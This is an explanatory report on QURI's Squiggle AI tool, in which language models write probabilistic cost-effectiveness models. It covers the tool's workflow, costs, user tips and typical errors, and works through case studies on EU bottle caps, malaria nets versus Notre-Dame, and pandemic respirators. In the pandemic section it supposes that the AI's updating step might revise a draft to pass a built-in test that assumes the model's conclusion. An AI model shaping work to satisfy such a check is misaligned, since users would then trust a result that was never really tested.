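# Squiggle AI: what QURI learned from having language models write cost-effectiveness models

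## What Squiggle AI is and how it writes a model

Squiggle AI is a web tool that turns a question in plain English, such as whether a small charity should pay for a workplace chat service, into a numerical model that computes an answer. A language model (an AI system that produces text or code from a prompt) writes the code in Squiggle, a small programming language in which a quantity can be a range of possibilities instead of a single number. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that works on forecasting and estimation, built the language and the tool. Its founder, Ozzie Gooen, announced Squiggle AI on 3 January 2025, and QURI stopped developing new software in June 2026.

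Gooen started QURI in 2019 to work at the intersection of software and epistemics, the study of how people form beliefs and how they could form them better. The team stayed small. Nuño Sempere did research there for a few years, Slava Matyuhin then engineered Squiggle, and Gooen worked mostly alone in the last year (Gooen, 2026, *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*). QURI mainly aimed to help researchers in the overlapping rationalist and effective altruism communities. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good with limited money and time.

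Organisations in those communities rely heavily on cost-effectiveness models, which calculate how much good an action does per unit of money spent, such as deaths averted per thousand dollars or staff time saved per dollar of subscription. Hard data rarely cover every term, so the modeller fills the gaps with Fermi estimates, which break an unknown quantity into factors that are easier to guess. The textbook example is estimating the number of piano tuners in a city by guessing the number of households, the share that own a piano, how often a piano needs tuning and how many pianos a tuner can tune in a year.

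The arithmetic is easy, but Gooen (2025) reported in *Introducing Squiggle AI*, the launch post, that even highly skilled experts in a subject frequently struggled with the basic programming and often made errors in their models. Language models looked like a way around this because Fermi estimates tend to follow simple patterns and reuse common assumptions. Cost-effectiveness models also often repeat the same sub-calculations, and they apply to a very wide range of decisions, from charitable giving to government policy.

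Squiggle AI is slower and more expensive than asking a chatbot for an estimate, but it produces a model that users can edit. Someone who thinks an assumption is too generous by a factor of two can halve it and see how the result changes, which they can't do with a bare answer from a chatbot. Gooen (2024), in *Enhancing Mathematical Modeling with LLMs*, granted that language models often gave surprisingly good estimates by informal reasoning, without formal code. Gooen's case for Squiggle AI was that some users want reasoning they can inspect, change and document.

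### Squiggle in seven lines

In one of the launch examples, Squiggle AI estimates the cost-effectiveness of Slack Pro, the paid version of a workplace chat service, for a ten-person nonprofit. Its model assumes that a searchable message archive saves users 1 to 4 hours a month, and it estimates a return of roughly ten times the cost. The program below is a smaller version of that calculation. Its prices, $40 for an hour of staff time and $9 per user per month, are illustrative assumptions and do not come from QURI's model.

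```
staff = 10
hoursSaved = 1 to 4      // per person per month
valuePerHour = 40        // dollars, assumed
pricePerUser = 9         // dollars per month, assumed
benefit = staff * hoursSaved * valuePerHour
cost = staff * pricePerUser
benefit / cost
```

This is ordinary arithmetic except for `1 to 4`, which stands for a probability distribution, a description of the values the hours saved could take and how likely each one is. QURI defines "to" in Squiggle's function reference as a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval between the two numbers. That interval is meant to contain the true value nine times in ten, so the model leaves a 5% chance that staff save less than an hour and a 5% chance that they save more than four.

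A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Guesstimate, an older QURI tool, works like a spreadsheet with ranges in its cells. *Input Types*, part of its manual, recommends a lognormal distribution for a quantity that must be positive, is probably toward the low end of its range, and has a long tail of larger possible values. Hours saved fit that description fairly well.

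The two endpoints determine the whole curve. The median is 2 hours, rather than the arithmetic midpoint of 2.5, because the midpoint on the logarithmic scale is (ln 1 + ln 4) / 2 = ln 2. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve lie 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 4 / (2 × 1.645), or about 0.42. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by e raised to half the square of that standard deviation. Here the mean is 2 × 1.09, or about 2.2 hours, which is above the median because the long right tail raises the average.

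Benefit and cost both scale with the number of staff, so the ten staff cancel out, and the return is 40/9, or about 4.4, times the hours saved. The median return is therefore 8.9 times the cost and the mean 9.7 times, with a 90% interval from 4.4 to 17.8.

A pocket calculator is enough when only one input is uncertain. If the value of an hour of staff time is also uncertain, at `25 to 64` dollars instead of exactly 40, multiplying low by low and high by high gives a return between 2.8 and 28. That range is too wide for a 90% interval, because the return gets near either end only if both inputs land near the same extreme. Squiggle gets the right width by Monte Carlo sampling. It draws a random value for each uncertain input, does the calculation, repeats this many times, and takes the spread of the results as the answer. If the two inputs are independent, the 90% interval is about 4 to 21.

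Squiggle runs on JavaScript, the programming language of web browsers, so people can run models on a web page. QURI's site for this is Squiggle Hub, which it described in *Announcing Squiggle Hub* as a more powerful but less visual version of Guesstimate. Squiggle AI runs on the same site. The user fills in a form on the left of the screen, and the code appears in the middle and the results on the right. Users don't need to know Squiggle to make a request, though knowing what `1 to 4` means helps them read the result.

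Soon after the launch, one user asked Gooen whether QURI needed its own language. The user thought Python notebooks with PyMC, an established statistics library, could be just as interactive and could handle larger models. Gooen answered that QURI had tuned Squiggle's interface for this kind of estimation and could easily customise it, and that promising outside projects tended to fizzle out after people had committed to them. Gooen added that Squiggle AI, despite its name, was fairly independent of Squiggle, since most of the software and most of the lessons would carry over to another language.

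### From request to finished model

Because Squiggle is a young language, language models do not naturally write valid Squiggle code, and their attempts need more troubleshooting than the same request would in a better-established language. To help with this, Squiggle AI starts by giving the model around 20,000 tokens of information about Squiggle. (A token is a word or a piece of one, so this is perhaps 15,000 words.) The material is the same in every call, so the tool uses prompt caching, which means the AI provider keeps the processed text for reuse and QURI avoids paying full price for it each time.

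QURI also publishes a prompt that people can paste into other chatbots, and a Squiggle Bot inside ChatGPT. Gooen rated these as usable if necessary but generally much less powerful than Squiggle AI, which adds a sequence of four steps, each with its own instructions. QURI split up the work because putting every instruction into one or two big prompts did not work reliably. Language models tend to miss large parts of very long prompts.

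*Generation* happens once. The language model reads the user's request and writes a first version of the program, trying to follow QURI's style guide. It includes some tests, which are lines that check the program's results against expectations. A test in the Slack model might require that the return never falls below zero.

*Bug fixing* comes next, and it repeats until the code runs. The language model tries to fix parsing errors, where the code breaks Squiggle's grammar, and runtime errors, where the calculation fails partway. Much of the work of building Squiggle AI went into this problem. The developers compiled a long list of mistakes that language models commonly make in Squiggle, with solutions, and put most of it into the prompts. They also wrote pattern-matching rules and formal code checks to detect common errors.

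All this ensures only that the program runs. The bug-fixing step would catch a misspelled variable in the draft Slack model, such as `hourSaved` for `hoursSaved`, because the calculation would halt. But if the draft had `10 to 40` hours where it should have had `1 to 4`, the code would run without an error and give a return of nearly a hundred times the cost.

The *updating estimates* step is meant to catch a number like that. The language model checks the model's results and makes changes if a test has failed or an output looks suspicious. The user chooses how many times to run the step, under a setting labelled "Numeric", and can choose zero. It is a weaker safeguard than bug fixing because spotting a suspicious output takes judgement, while an error message is unambiguous. The same language model that made the guesses also reviews them, and its guesses tend to be overconfident.

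*Documenting*, also optional and repeatable, brings the code closer to the style guide. It usually improves the notes on the variables and explains the model more fully. It sometimes also adjusts variables or reorganises code, so the numbers are worth checking again afterwards.

Either optional step can break working code, in which case the process returns to bug fixing before it continues. In QURI's informal testing, more rounds of updating and documenting seemed to improve the result, up to a point. The user sees each step as it happens and detailed logs at the end. Squiggle AI returns the most recent version that worked or, if errors remain, the last one that failed.

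QURI calls a complete run, from request to finished model, a workflow, and offers two kinds. "Create" takes a request in plain English and starts with generation. "Improve", also called "Edit" in QURI's instructions, takes existing Squiggle code, fixes anything broken and makes the changes the user asks for. A user might run "Create" to get the Slack model and then "Improve" to replace the fixed $40 with a range, or to subtract the working hours staff lose to chatting.

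### Cost, speed and limits at launch

At launch, every step ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. A single call cost between 1 and 4 cents, typically about 2, and a full workflow cost $0.10 to $0.35. QURI paid these costs, although users could choose to pay by supplying their own key to Anthropic's service. Most workflows took 20 seconds to 3 minutes. At 5 to 10 seconds per call, a 20-second workflow has time for two to four calls, while a $0.35 workflow would include about seventeen at 2 cents each. Extra rounds of bug fixing and the optional steps presumably account for most of the difference.

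Finished models were typically 100 to 200 lines long, though the central calculation could be much shorter. It took 12 lines in a model comparing the restoration of Notre-Dame cathedral with a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often returned no more than about 200 lines in one response, which limited the length of finished models and how much a single step could write or change. Complex requests often failed or needed several attempts. Squiggle AI could usually add many considerations to a model, but had trouble when some of them required difficult functions.

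Squiggle AI did not search the web. Its numbers came from the language model's training or from what the user typed into the form, so the subscription price in the Slack model could be out of date unless the user looked it up and supplied it. When a reader of the launch post suggested connecting the tool to a search service, Gooen replied that this was one of the top things QURI was considering, and that it depended on developer time.

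Workflows also stalled frequently because the tool had hit a rate limit (a provider's cap on a customer's usage in a given period) or the account had run out of credit. The usual remedy was to start another workflow. Charts were also a weak spot. One user who tried to recreate some risk-modelling plots eventually got most of them, but more slowly and with more frustration than when asking Claude directly. Replying under *Introducing Squiggle AI*, Gooen described the tool as suited to "some fairly specific use cases", chiefly cost-effectiveness models without much functional complexity, and suggested that people who wanted elaborate custom diagrams would probably do better with JavaScript.

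### Changes of language model

Some of these limits came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than the four-step process, so they changed when QURI switched language models. QURI first switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, soon after Anthropic released it on 24 February 2025. The new model could produce up to 128,000 tokens in one response, more than fifteen times as many as other Claude models (Willison, 2025). In QURI's limited early trials, Squiggle models grew from roughly 200 lines to roughly 500. Longer Squiggle models also take more work to read, and Gooen had already called making complex models understandable a significant challenge when the limit was 200 lines.

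In late 2025 QURI changed models again, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model from xAI. QURI reported meaningful improvements in code generation from its initial testing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* (2025), Haiku 4.5 wrote code about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model five months earlier, at one-third of the cost and more than twice the speed. These savings add up because Squiggle AI may call its language model a dozen times to answer one request. Squiggle AI's launch figures for cost and time apply only to runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

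## Getting a usable model and checking it

Code that runs can still give a bad estimate, so QURI told users in *Introducing Squiggle AI* to treat the output as a starting point and not to trust its default distributions or key assumptions. It also gave tips for getting a better draft. The tips on length date from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the rest would apply to any language model that has to guess numbers.

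### QURI's procedure

QURI advised users to begin with a question that has a simple structure, such as whether a subscription saves more staff time than it costs. Difficult functions are the main thing to avoid. A model that only adds up a dozen costs and benefits is usually fine, but modeling an epidemic as it spreads through a population over time is much harder. Users can split the model for a large question into parts of 100 to 200 lines each.

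The request should include the key statistics, the outputs the user wants, and any side effects or unusual considerations. Since Squiggle AI did not search the web, QURI suggested collecting research with Perplexity, an AI search service, and taking related forecasts from prediction sites such as Metaculus and Manifold. If the request doesn't name the outputs, as in "Is Slack worth it?", the language model decides what to measure. A better request asks for the net benefit in dollars per year for ten staff, gives the current price, and mentions the time people lose to chatting. Results were private by default, but QURI's team could see them for diagnostic purposes, which matters to anyone pasting in an organisation's budget.

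For first drafts, QURI recommended setting both optional steps, updating estimates and documenting, to zero. It gave no reason, but polishing a draft that the user will throw away presumably wastes time and money. It also recommended running the same request two to four times, because different runs often reach very different results. Four runs cost at most $1.40 at launch prices. QURI typically picked each of its own launch examples from two or three attempts.

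The user then compares the drafts. Suppose one version of the Slack model gives a 90% interval of 2 to 6 times the cost and another gives 15 to 40. At most one of these intervals can contain the true value, so at least one draft has a bad input or a missing term, and comparing the two programs should show where they differ. The user can then develop the best draft with the "Improve" workflow, adding any good ideas from the others.

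The last step is to replace the key assumptions with one's own, which QURI told users to do extensively. In a model that mostly multiplies its inputs, those with the widest ranges relative to their size usually matter most. An input of `1 to 100` contributes about eleven times as much variance to the logarithm of the result as an input of `1 to 4`, because (ln 100)² is about eleven times (ln 4)². Testing the inputs one at a time costs nothing, since rerunning finished code does not call the language model.

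### How the models go wrong

QURI found that the language model's ranges were often far too narrow, despite warnings in the prompts. The usual sign is a tight range for something nobody has measured. In one launch example, the model estimated the social benefit of smoking to a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, which QURI called clearly overconfident. In another, it estimated the expected benefit of an HPV vaccine to a 30-year-old man at $1,000 to $100,000. That range looks less useful but probably reflects the uncertainty better.

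A grant by the charity evaluator GiveWell gives a useful comparison for the width of a model's intervals. In 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant to date, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) puts the 25th and 75th percentiles of the grant's cost-effectiveness at 5.4 and 20.8 times its benchmark, nearly a fourfold range. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, the 90% interval spans a factor of about 27. A Squiggle AI draft with a fourfold 90% interval for a less familiar charity would imply far less uncertainty than GiveWell had after months of work on a programme it knew well.

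Ranges can also be too narrow on one side. According to *Dist*, a page in Squiggle's function reference, `to` does not accept values of zero or less. A model that gives the hours saved by Slack as `1 to 4` therefore rules out Slack wasting time overall. A user who thinks this is possible needs a different distribution, such as a normal distribution that extends below zero.

Even when every input has a sensible range, the result's range can be too narrow if the model treats related inputs as independent. Suppose a benefit is the product of three quantities, each `1 to 4`. Each has a median of 2, so the product has a median of 8. On a logarithmic scale, each interval extends ln 2 either side of its centre. If the quantities are independent, the half-width for the product is the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths, which is √3 × ln 2, or about 1.2. Since e raised to 1.2 is about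 3.3, the product's 90% interval runs from 8/3.3 to 8 × 3.3, or about 2.4 to 27.

If the three quantities rise and fall together, the half-widths simply add up, and the interval is 1 to 64. In that case the true value falls outside 2.4 to 27 about a third of the time, instead of one time in ten. The mean changes too, from about 10 to about 18, so treating related inputs as independent can also bias the expected benefit. The difference is easy to miss in code:

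```
separate = (1 to 4) * (1 to 4) * (1 to 4)   // about 2.4 to 27
shared = 1 to 4
together = shared * shared * shared         // 1 to 64
```

Real inputs usually fall somewhere between these extremes. In a fuller Slack model, how well the team takes to the tool would affect the share of staff who use it, the hours each of them saves and how many months the team keeps using it. The remedy is to define that common cause as a variable and calculate the three inputs from it.

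Missing considerations are harder to notice because nothing in the code shows that they were left out. Comparing runs helps when one draft includes a term that another lacks. QURI's most-tested example, a new bubble tea shop in Berkeley, California, usually had a negative expected value once the model accounted for the risk of failure. A draft that omitted this risk would have made the shop look better.

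Disagreement between runs shows which assumptions are shaky, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The runs share a language model and often the same pasted research, so they can repeat the same mistake. In *Opinion fuzzing*, Gooen later proposed sampling answers across different language models, prompts and simulated perspectives.

The remaining failure is guessing the quantity that determines the answer instead of calculating it. In the code, the guess is a single line with a range, and it may appear among a hundred others carefully calculating quantities that matter little.

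### The EU bottle-cap rule

Since July 2024, drinks containers sold in the European Union have had to keep their caps attached. The European Commission's *5 things you should know about single use plastics* (2025) explains that this makes caps more likely to be recycled with their bottles and stops animals from swallowing them. When Gooen offered to run readers' questions through Squiggle AI, a commenter on the forum LessWrong asked for a cost-benefit analysis of the rule. The commenter wanted four outputs: a table of key costs and benefits, the drinks industry's cost of switching, the change in litter over five years, and the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) consumers would gain or lose over the same period. A QALY is one year of life in full health.

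Gooen ran the request as written, then again with information from Perplexity pasted in, and posted two models from each version, but summarised the results only for the pair with the added data. Both models in that pair estimated a cost of roughly €5.1 billion and a gain of around 30 to 3,000 QALYs, with each QALY valued at about €50,000 to €150,000. The health gain is therefore worth between €1.5 million (30 × €50,000) and €450 million (3,000 × €150,000). Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the cost, so the estimated net loss is around €5.1 billion.

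Gooen did not calculate how far off the QALY estimate would have to be to reverse this verdict, but we can work it out from the published figures. At €150,000 per QALY, the rule breaks even if it gains €5.1 billion / €150,000 = 34,000 QALYs, which is 11 times the top of the models' range. At €50,000 per QALY, it needs 102,000, which is 34 times the top of the range.

The cost estimate looks plausible. An industry-commissioned report by the consultancy PwC put the cost of adapting some 1,350 bottling lines at €2.7 billion to €8.7 billion, according to New Food's *PwC report claims tethered bottle caps means more plastic, more carbon*. This may not be independent confirmation, since Perplexity could have found the same report. But even at €2.7 billion, the rule would need at least 18,000 QALYs to break even, six times the top of the range. PwC also estimated that the new caps would add as much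 as 381,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. At an assumed price of €100 per tonne, that is €38 million, so leaving it out of a model would change the result little.

The benefit is much less certain. Gooen's hunch was that the models were reasonable as a first pass, but that the QALY estimate was the most suspect part. In both models it was a direct guess with no sub-model behind it, and Gooen thought the range was wildly overconfident if it was meant to include sea life. If the ranges for the number of QALYs and the price of a QALY are both 90% intervals, the number of QALYs accounts for about 95% of the variance in the logarithm of the benefit's value.

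The request may have caused some of the trouble. It mentioned protecting sea life as a purpose of the rule but specified QALYs gained or lost by consumers, so a model that followed it literally would leave the animals out.

Gooen suggested building further models of this one parameter. A sub-model might multiply the number of caps kept out of the environment, the share that would have reached the sea, the harm to animals per cap, and the value of avoiding that harm. There is evidence for at least the direction of the first factor. Packaging Insights' *One year on* reports that Zwerfinator, a Dutch environmental group, found fewer littered caps after the rule took effect. The last two factors are much harder to estimate. If the 90% intervals for the first two factors each span a factor of 10 and those for the last two each span a factor of 100, the interval for the product spans a factor of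 about 1,450, even if all four are independent, compared with a factor of 100 for the models' direct guess.

Another check is to estimate how much the rule's other benefits would have to be worth to justify its cost. Spread over five years, €5.1 billion is about €1 billion a year, or €2.30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. Someone who would pay that much for cleaner beaches and fewer animals choking on plastic could reasonably support the rule even if it had no effect on human health. The adapted bottling lines will probably last longer than five years, which lowers the annual cost. The Squiggle models give good reason to think the rule is a poor way to improve consumers' health, but they barely cover its benefits for wildlife and litter.

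### A billion dollars for mosquito nets or Notre-Dame

One of the launch examples compares a $1 billion donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds mosquito nets, with spending on the restoration of Notre-Dame. In the model, the donation produces 8 million QALYs through better health, and the restoration produces 9,000 through tourism. That works out to $125 per QALY for the nets and about $111,000 for the cathedral, nearly 900 times as much. QURI did not check the QALY figures against outside estimates in the post.

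The $125 figure holds up well. GiveWell expects its $276 million grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, or roughly $4,100 per death. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives a higher average of $5,500 per life saved for the funding it directed to the foundation in 2022–2024. Most people who die of malaria are young children, so each death averted might add 60 years of healthy life, which would put the cost at $69 to $92 per QALY. If each future year counts for 3% less than the one before, those 60 years are worth about 28, and the cost is about $150 to $200 per QALY. Squiggle AI's estimate falls between these two ranges.

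The foundation tells donors that $2 buys a net, but GiveWell estimates that each additional net costs about $6 to buy and distribute. The difference is mainly delivery costs, including those that other funders pay. A language model could easily have used the $2 price and overstated the benefit per dollar about threefold.

The model's answer also assumes that the foundation could spend $1 billion as effectively as it spends smaller sums. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving supports AMF with significant gift* reports that it received $347 million in its 2026 financial year, including GiveWell's record grant. A separate page where the foundation tracks its funds lists an immediate funding gap of only $70 million for its approved programmes. The foundation would have to hold a billion dollars for future campaigns, and it likes to have money about three years before it distributes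 nets.

The foundation estimates that it could spend far more over a longer period, using $4 billion to $5 billion between 2030 and 2035 to prevent more than 600,000 deaths. That is at most $6,700 to $8,300 per death prevented, up to twice the cost under GiveWell's grant. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they rest on different methods and the later one uses future prices. But there is good reason to expect costs to rise, since each net saves fewer lives as the money spreads to places with less malaria. GiveWell estimates that malaria kills 0.88% of young children each year in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 0.47% in Chad and 0.25% in Zambia. GiveWell also worried that its grant might lead other funders to cut their spending on malaria.

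Constant cost is therefore a generous assumption, but the ranking doesn't depend on it. At $8,300 per death averted, and with the 3% discount, $1 billion buys about 3.3 million QALYs, which is still around 370 times the model's figure for Notre-Dame.

The 9,000 QALYs for the cathedral are much harder to check. Suppose the restoration makes possible 12 million visits a year for 50 years, and that nobody else would have paid for it. Spread over those 600 million visits, 9,000 QALYs come to about eight minutes of healthy life per visit. If each visit were worth as much as an extra day of life, the total would be 1.6 million QALYs. Even on that very generous assumption the nets would still be better, but by a factor of between two and five instead of nearly 900, so the ratio depends almost entirely on a value judgement.

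### What a quick model can settle

Both examples worked as first drafts. The code in each laid out the terms of the problem and made it fairly easy to find the number that needed more thought. They also worked as quick checks, because the gaps were so large that even big errors wouldn't change the conclusions. For example, the health case for the bottle-cap rule holds only if even the top end of the QALY estimate is at least 11 times too low.

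Many real decisions are closer than that. GiveWell's estimates for its four top charities range from $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved, less than a twofold difference. Unedited drafts whose answers vary widely from run to run cannot rank charities that close together. Such a model also could not have settled GiveWell's grant on its own, because GiveWell considered the foundation's record in a country with poor transport and a high risk of fraud, its lack of experience managing distribution directly, and the burden on the national malaria programme.

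A model can also give an expert something specific to correct. One LessWrong reader asked Squiggle AI about a field the reader knew nothing about but a roommate knew well, and found the structure extremely useful for drawing out the roommate's knowledge. An expert who would struggle to write a model from scratch can often see at once that an estimate such as `hoursSaved = 1 to 4` is too high, or that something important is missing.

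## What is known about the quality of the models

At launch, QURI had no quantitative measure of how good Squiggle AI's models were. QURI gave two reasons. Cost-effectiveness estimates have no agreed true answer to score against, since nobody can observe the same world with and without a grant. Formal evaluations are also complex and expensive to run, and QURI wrote that it would do more of them with more time and money. Meanwhile, it relied on its founder's experience, three workshops and a few dozen outside users to judge the models.

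### Early use

Gooen, who led the project and used the tool more than anyone, reported that the time needed to make a model fell from 2–3 hours to 10–30 minutes. For quick gut checks, Gooen often found the raw output informative enough to use without editing. This is decent evidence about speed, though it comes from one expert user. Gooen did not compare the quickly made models with the slower ones, so the report doesn't show whether they were accurate.

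About 20 people attended the workshops, and they strongly preferred Squiggle AI to writing code by hand, probably partly because writing in an unfamiliar programming language is tedious. In the months before the launch, 30 people outside QURI ran 168 workflows, an average of 5.6 each. If they followed QURI's advice to run each request two to four times, they asked an average of only one to three questions each. QURI did not report how many of them came back, or whether anyone changed a decision because of a model.

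The launch examples are the easiest evidence to inspect, but QURI picked each one from two or three attempts. If drafts vary at random, the best of three falls on average at the 75th percentile of quality, so a single run would usually produce something worse.

### The $300 Fermi contest

A month after the launch, *$300 Fermi Model Competition* (Gooen, 2025) announced a prize for the best "interesting and informative" Fermi estimate, made with or without AI. The main judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model behind Squiggle AI at the time. It rated each entry from 0 to 10 on four criteria, and QURI averaged three runs. Under QURI's (2025) published rules, surprise counted for 40% of the score, and relevance to the rationalist and effective altruism communities, robustness and model quality counted for 20% each. QURI's staff could also penalise entries that gamed the judge, but saw no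 need to.

*Fermi Model Competition Evaluation Results* (2025) lists eight scored entries:

| Rank | Entrant | Score | Surprise | Relevance | Robustness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dmartin89 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| 2 | kairos_ | 7.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | Shankar Sivarajan | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| 4 | Joey Marcellino | 7.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| 5 | Denkenberger | 6.6 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
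| 6 | Steven Byrnes | 6.5 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 7 | niplav | 5.8 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 8 | Shankar Sivarajan | 5.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 6.2 |

The score for kairos_ is 0.4 × 7.0 + 0.2 × (9.0 + 7.0 + 8.0) = 7.6. The entry from niplav got the same marks for robustness and quality but finished five places lower. Surprise accounts for about 1.5 of the 1.8 points between them, and relevance for the other 0.3. niplav estimated how many person-years of AI research people have done so far (150,000 to 5.4 million), and the judge found the answer close to what an informed reader would expect.

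The kairos_ entry shows that the robustness mark can mean little. It estimated that if everyone in the West gave a tenth of their income to highly effective charities, about $4 trillion a year, they would save 12 million lives a year. The formula multiplies a maximum number of savable lives, assumed to be 10 to 15 million, by 1 − e^(−D/S), where D is the money donated and S is the scale at which good opportunities run out. With S at $100 billion, D/S is 40 and the second factor is almost exactly 1. Even with S at $1 trillion, it would be 0.98. The estimate of 12 million is therefore just the assumed maximum. The judge listed as a surprising finding that the result was at the maximum, and gave the entry 7.0 for robustness.

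The judge also scored generously. It was prompted to grade on a curve with 5 as the median expectation, yet no entry scored below 5 for robustness or quality. The winning entry, which valued the patents that climate migrants might produce at $148 billion over 30 years, had no specific citations in its code. In one run the judge noted this, inferred from the code's comments that the research had been thorough, and gave the model 9 out of 10 for quality. Averaging three runs reduces random variation but does not correct a bias common to all three.

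One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the weight given to surprise. The commenter wrote that extreme numbers might only mean that a model is wrong, and that it was unclear whether anyone had to believe a result for it to count as surprising. Gooen replied that surprise is arguably what makes a model interesting, since a large model that returns the answer you started with isn't very useful. A surprising but poor model would lose marks on the other criteria and end up with a mediocre score.

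That would work if the judge gave poor models low marks, but its robustness marks ranged only from 5.3 to 7.2, a difference worth less than 0.4 points in the final score. Differences in quality marks were worth about 0.5 points, and differences in surprise marks more than 1.7. The heavy weight on surprise suits QURI's stated aim for the contest, which was to find creative uses of AI, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to accuracy.

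The first published ranking was also wrong. QURI announced kairos_ as the winner, narrowly ahead of Sivarajan. A participant then found a calculation error in the results app, which Gooen had said was coded quickly with AI. When QURI redid the calculations, dmartin89's surprise score rose sharply, and dmartin89 won. Gooen personally paid for an extra $100 prize for kairos_.

Only two entrants said they had used Squiggle AI, and the others named Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek or o3-mini. Denkenberger's entry came directly from Squiggle AI, while niplav wrote a model by hand and then asked the tool to revise it. The revised model has separate growth rates for the periods when interest in AI collapsed. Its range spans a factor of 36, compared with a factor of 17 in the original, which ran from 380,000 to 6.3 million person-years. Both Squiggle AI entries scored 8.0 for quality, behind only the winner,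 but two entries scored by a lenient judge are weak evidence.

Gooen said QURI would write a longer post on the contest's lessons if time permitted. It does not seem to have done so, and *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* mentions no such post.

### Pandemic plans or a stockpile of respirators

The contest entry most useful for judging Squiggle AI came from researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to keep people fed and supplied through global catastrophes. They wanted to compare two ways of protecting essential US workers from an extremely contagious and deadly pandemic. One is to stockpile high-grade respirators beforehand. The other is to research and plan measures that could expand quickly once the pandemic starts, such as germicidal ultraviolet light, air filtration and housing at the workplace.

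Denkenberger (2025) reported that Squiggle AI, without any numbers from the team, estimated planning to be 34 times as cost-effective as stockpiling, with a range of 8.5 to 140. When the team asked it to count only philanthropic money, the estimate was 47 times, with a range of 23 to 100. The team thought the tool's numbers looked sensible. Its one outside check was biosecurity researcher Kevin Esvelt's estimate that an adequate US stockpile would cost $20 billion, which is at the top of the model's range of $4 billion to $20 billion.

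The code makes it possible to see where the two results come from. These are approximate medians, worked out from the inputs:

| | All spending | Philanthropic money only |
|---|---|---|
| Essential workers | 17 million | 50 million |
| Cost of stockpile | $8.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Cost of planning | $170 million | $70 million |
| Measure of success | Chance of preventing collapse | Workers' lives saved |
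| Advantage of planning | 34 times | 47 times |

In the all-spending model, stockpiling has a higher chance of preventing collapse than planning, roughly 37% against 25%. Planning is still more cost-effective because it costs about a fiftieth as much. The probability of a pandemic affects both options equally, so it cancels out of the comparison.

Esvelt's figure therefore helps check one important input, the cost of the stockpile. It is at the very top of the model's range, which suggests that the model's estimate has the right order of magnitude but may be too low. Replacing the median of $8.5 billion with $20 billion would raise planning's advantage to about 80 times. ALLFED estimates that vital workers would need 33 million units of equipment, with a 90% interval of 16 million to 65 million. The model's inputs imply about 49 million respirators, including spares, which is reasonably close.

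Neither figure tests the cost of planning or its chance of success, and the benefit of planning is the least reliable part of the model. The whole 25% chance that the emergency measures work is attributed to planning, but governments and companies would surely improvise some of them without a plan. If improvisation alone had a 20% chance of preventing collapse, the plan would add only 5 percentage points, and its advantage would fall from 34 times to about 7. That is below the published range, because the range covers uncertainty about the inputs but not about what the model should compare.

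The prompt also favoured planning, because it told Squiggle AI to ignore money spent after the pandemic starts, on the grounds that plenty would be available by then. The cost of stockpiling therefore includes the equipment, while the cost of planning leaves out the lamps, filters and housing that would be bought later. This is a defensible choice for someone deciding how to spend money today, but it accounts for much of the gap in cost.

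The philanthropic model has worse problems. Its inputs multiply to 47 without any term for the share that governments would pay, so it seems not to follow the instruction that was supposed to distinguish it. It also counts workers' lives saved, although the prompt specified the probability of preventing the collapse of civilisation. Esvelt's figure of $20 billion is about nine times the model's cost for the stockpile. The 34 and 47 come from separately written models with different assumptions, so the difference between them is not reliable evidence of the effect of leaving out government money.

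One of the tests built into the philanthropic model checks that planning is more cost-effective than stockpiling. A draft that favoured stockpiling would have failed this test, and the updating step might then have revised it. The finished code doesn't show whether this happened. A user should delete any test that assumes the model's conclusion.

The contest judge missed all this. It praised the tests as an extra layer of validation and treated the agreement between the two cost scenarios as support for the result. The ALLFED team later drew a much more modest conclusion, which the all-spending model can support. In a post on protecting vital workers, ALLFED wrote that simple models, some informed by Squiggle AI, suggested that planning "may be competitive with or more cost-effective than" alternatives such as stockpiling, and that it might publish a more rigorous analysis.

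### Calibration tests and AI-written health models

Although QURI was right that there is no known correct value for a cost-effectiveness ratio, there is one for many of the inputs, so researchers can measure how often a language model's ranges for such quantities contain the correct value.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, on 500 Fermi questions from Science Olympiad, an American school competition. A typical question asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the answer is a power of ten. The models gave ranges at several confidence levels. Their 99% ranges contained the true answer about 65% of the time on average. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed the result. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, and its 99% ranges 64%.

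If the 90% intervals in a Squiggle model contained the truth only 63% of the time, every range would need to be roughly 1.8 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. This assumes that errors follow a bell curve on that scale, where a 63% interval extends 0.9 standard deviations either side of the centre and a 90% interval extends 1.645. A range of `1 to 4` hours saved by Slack would become roughly 0.6 to 7. If the inputs' errors are independent and every range is too narrow by the same factor, multiplying the inputs gives a range that is also too narrow by that factor.

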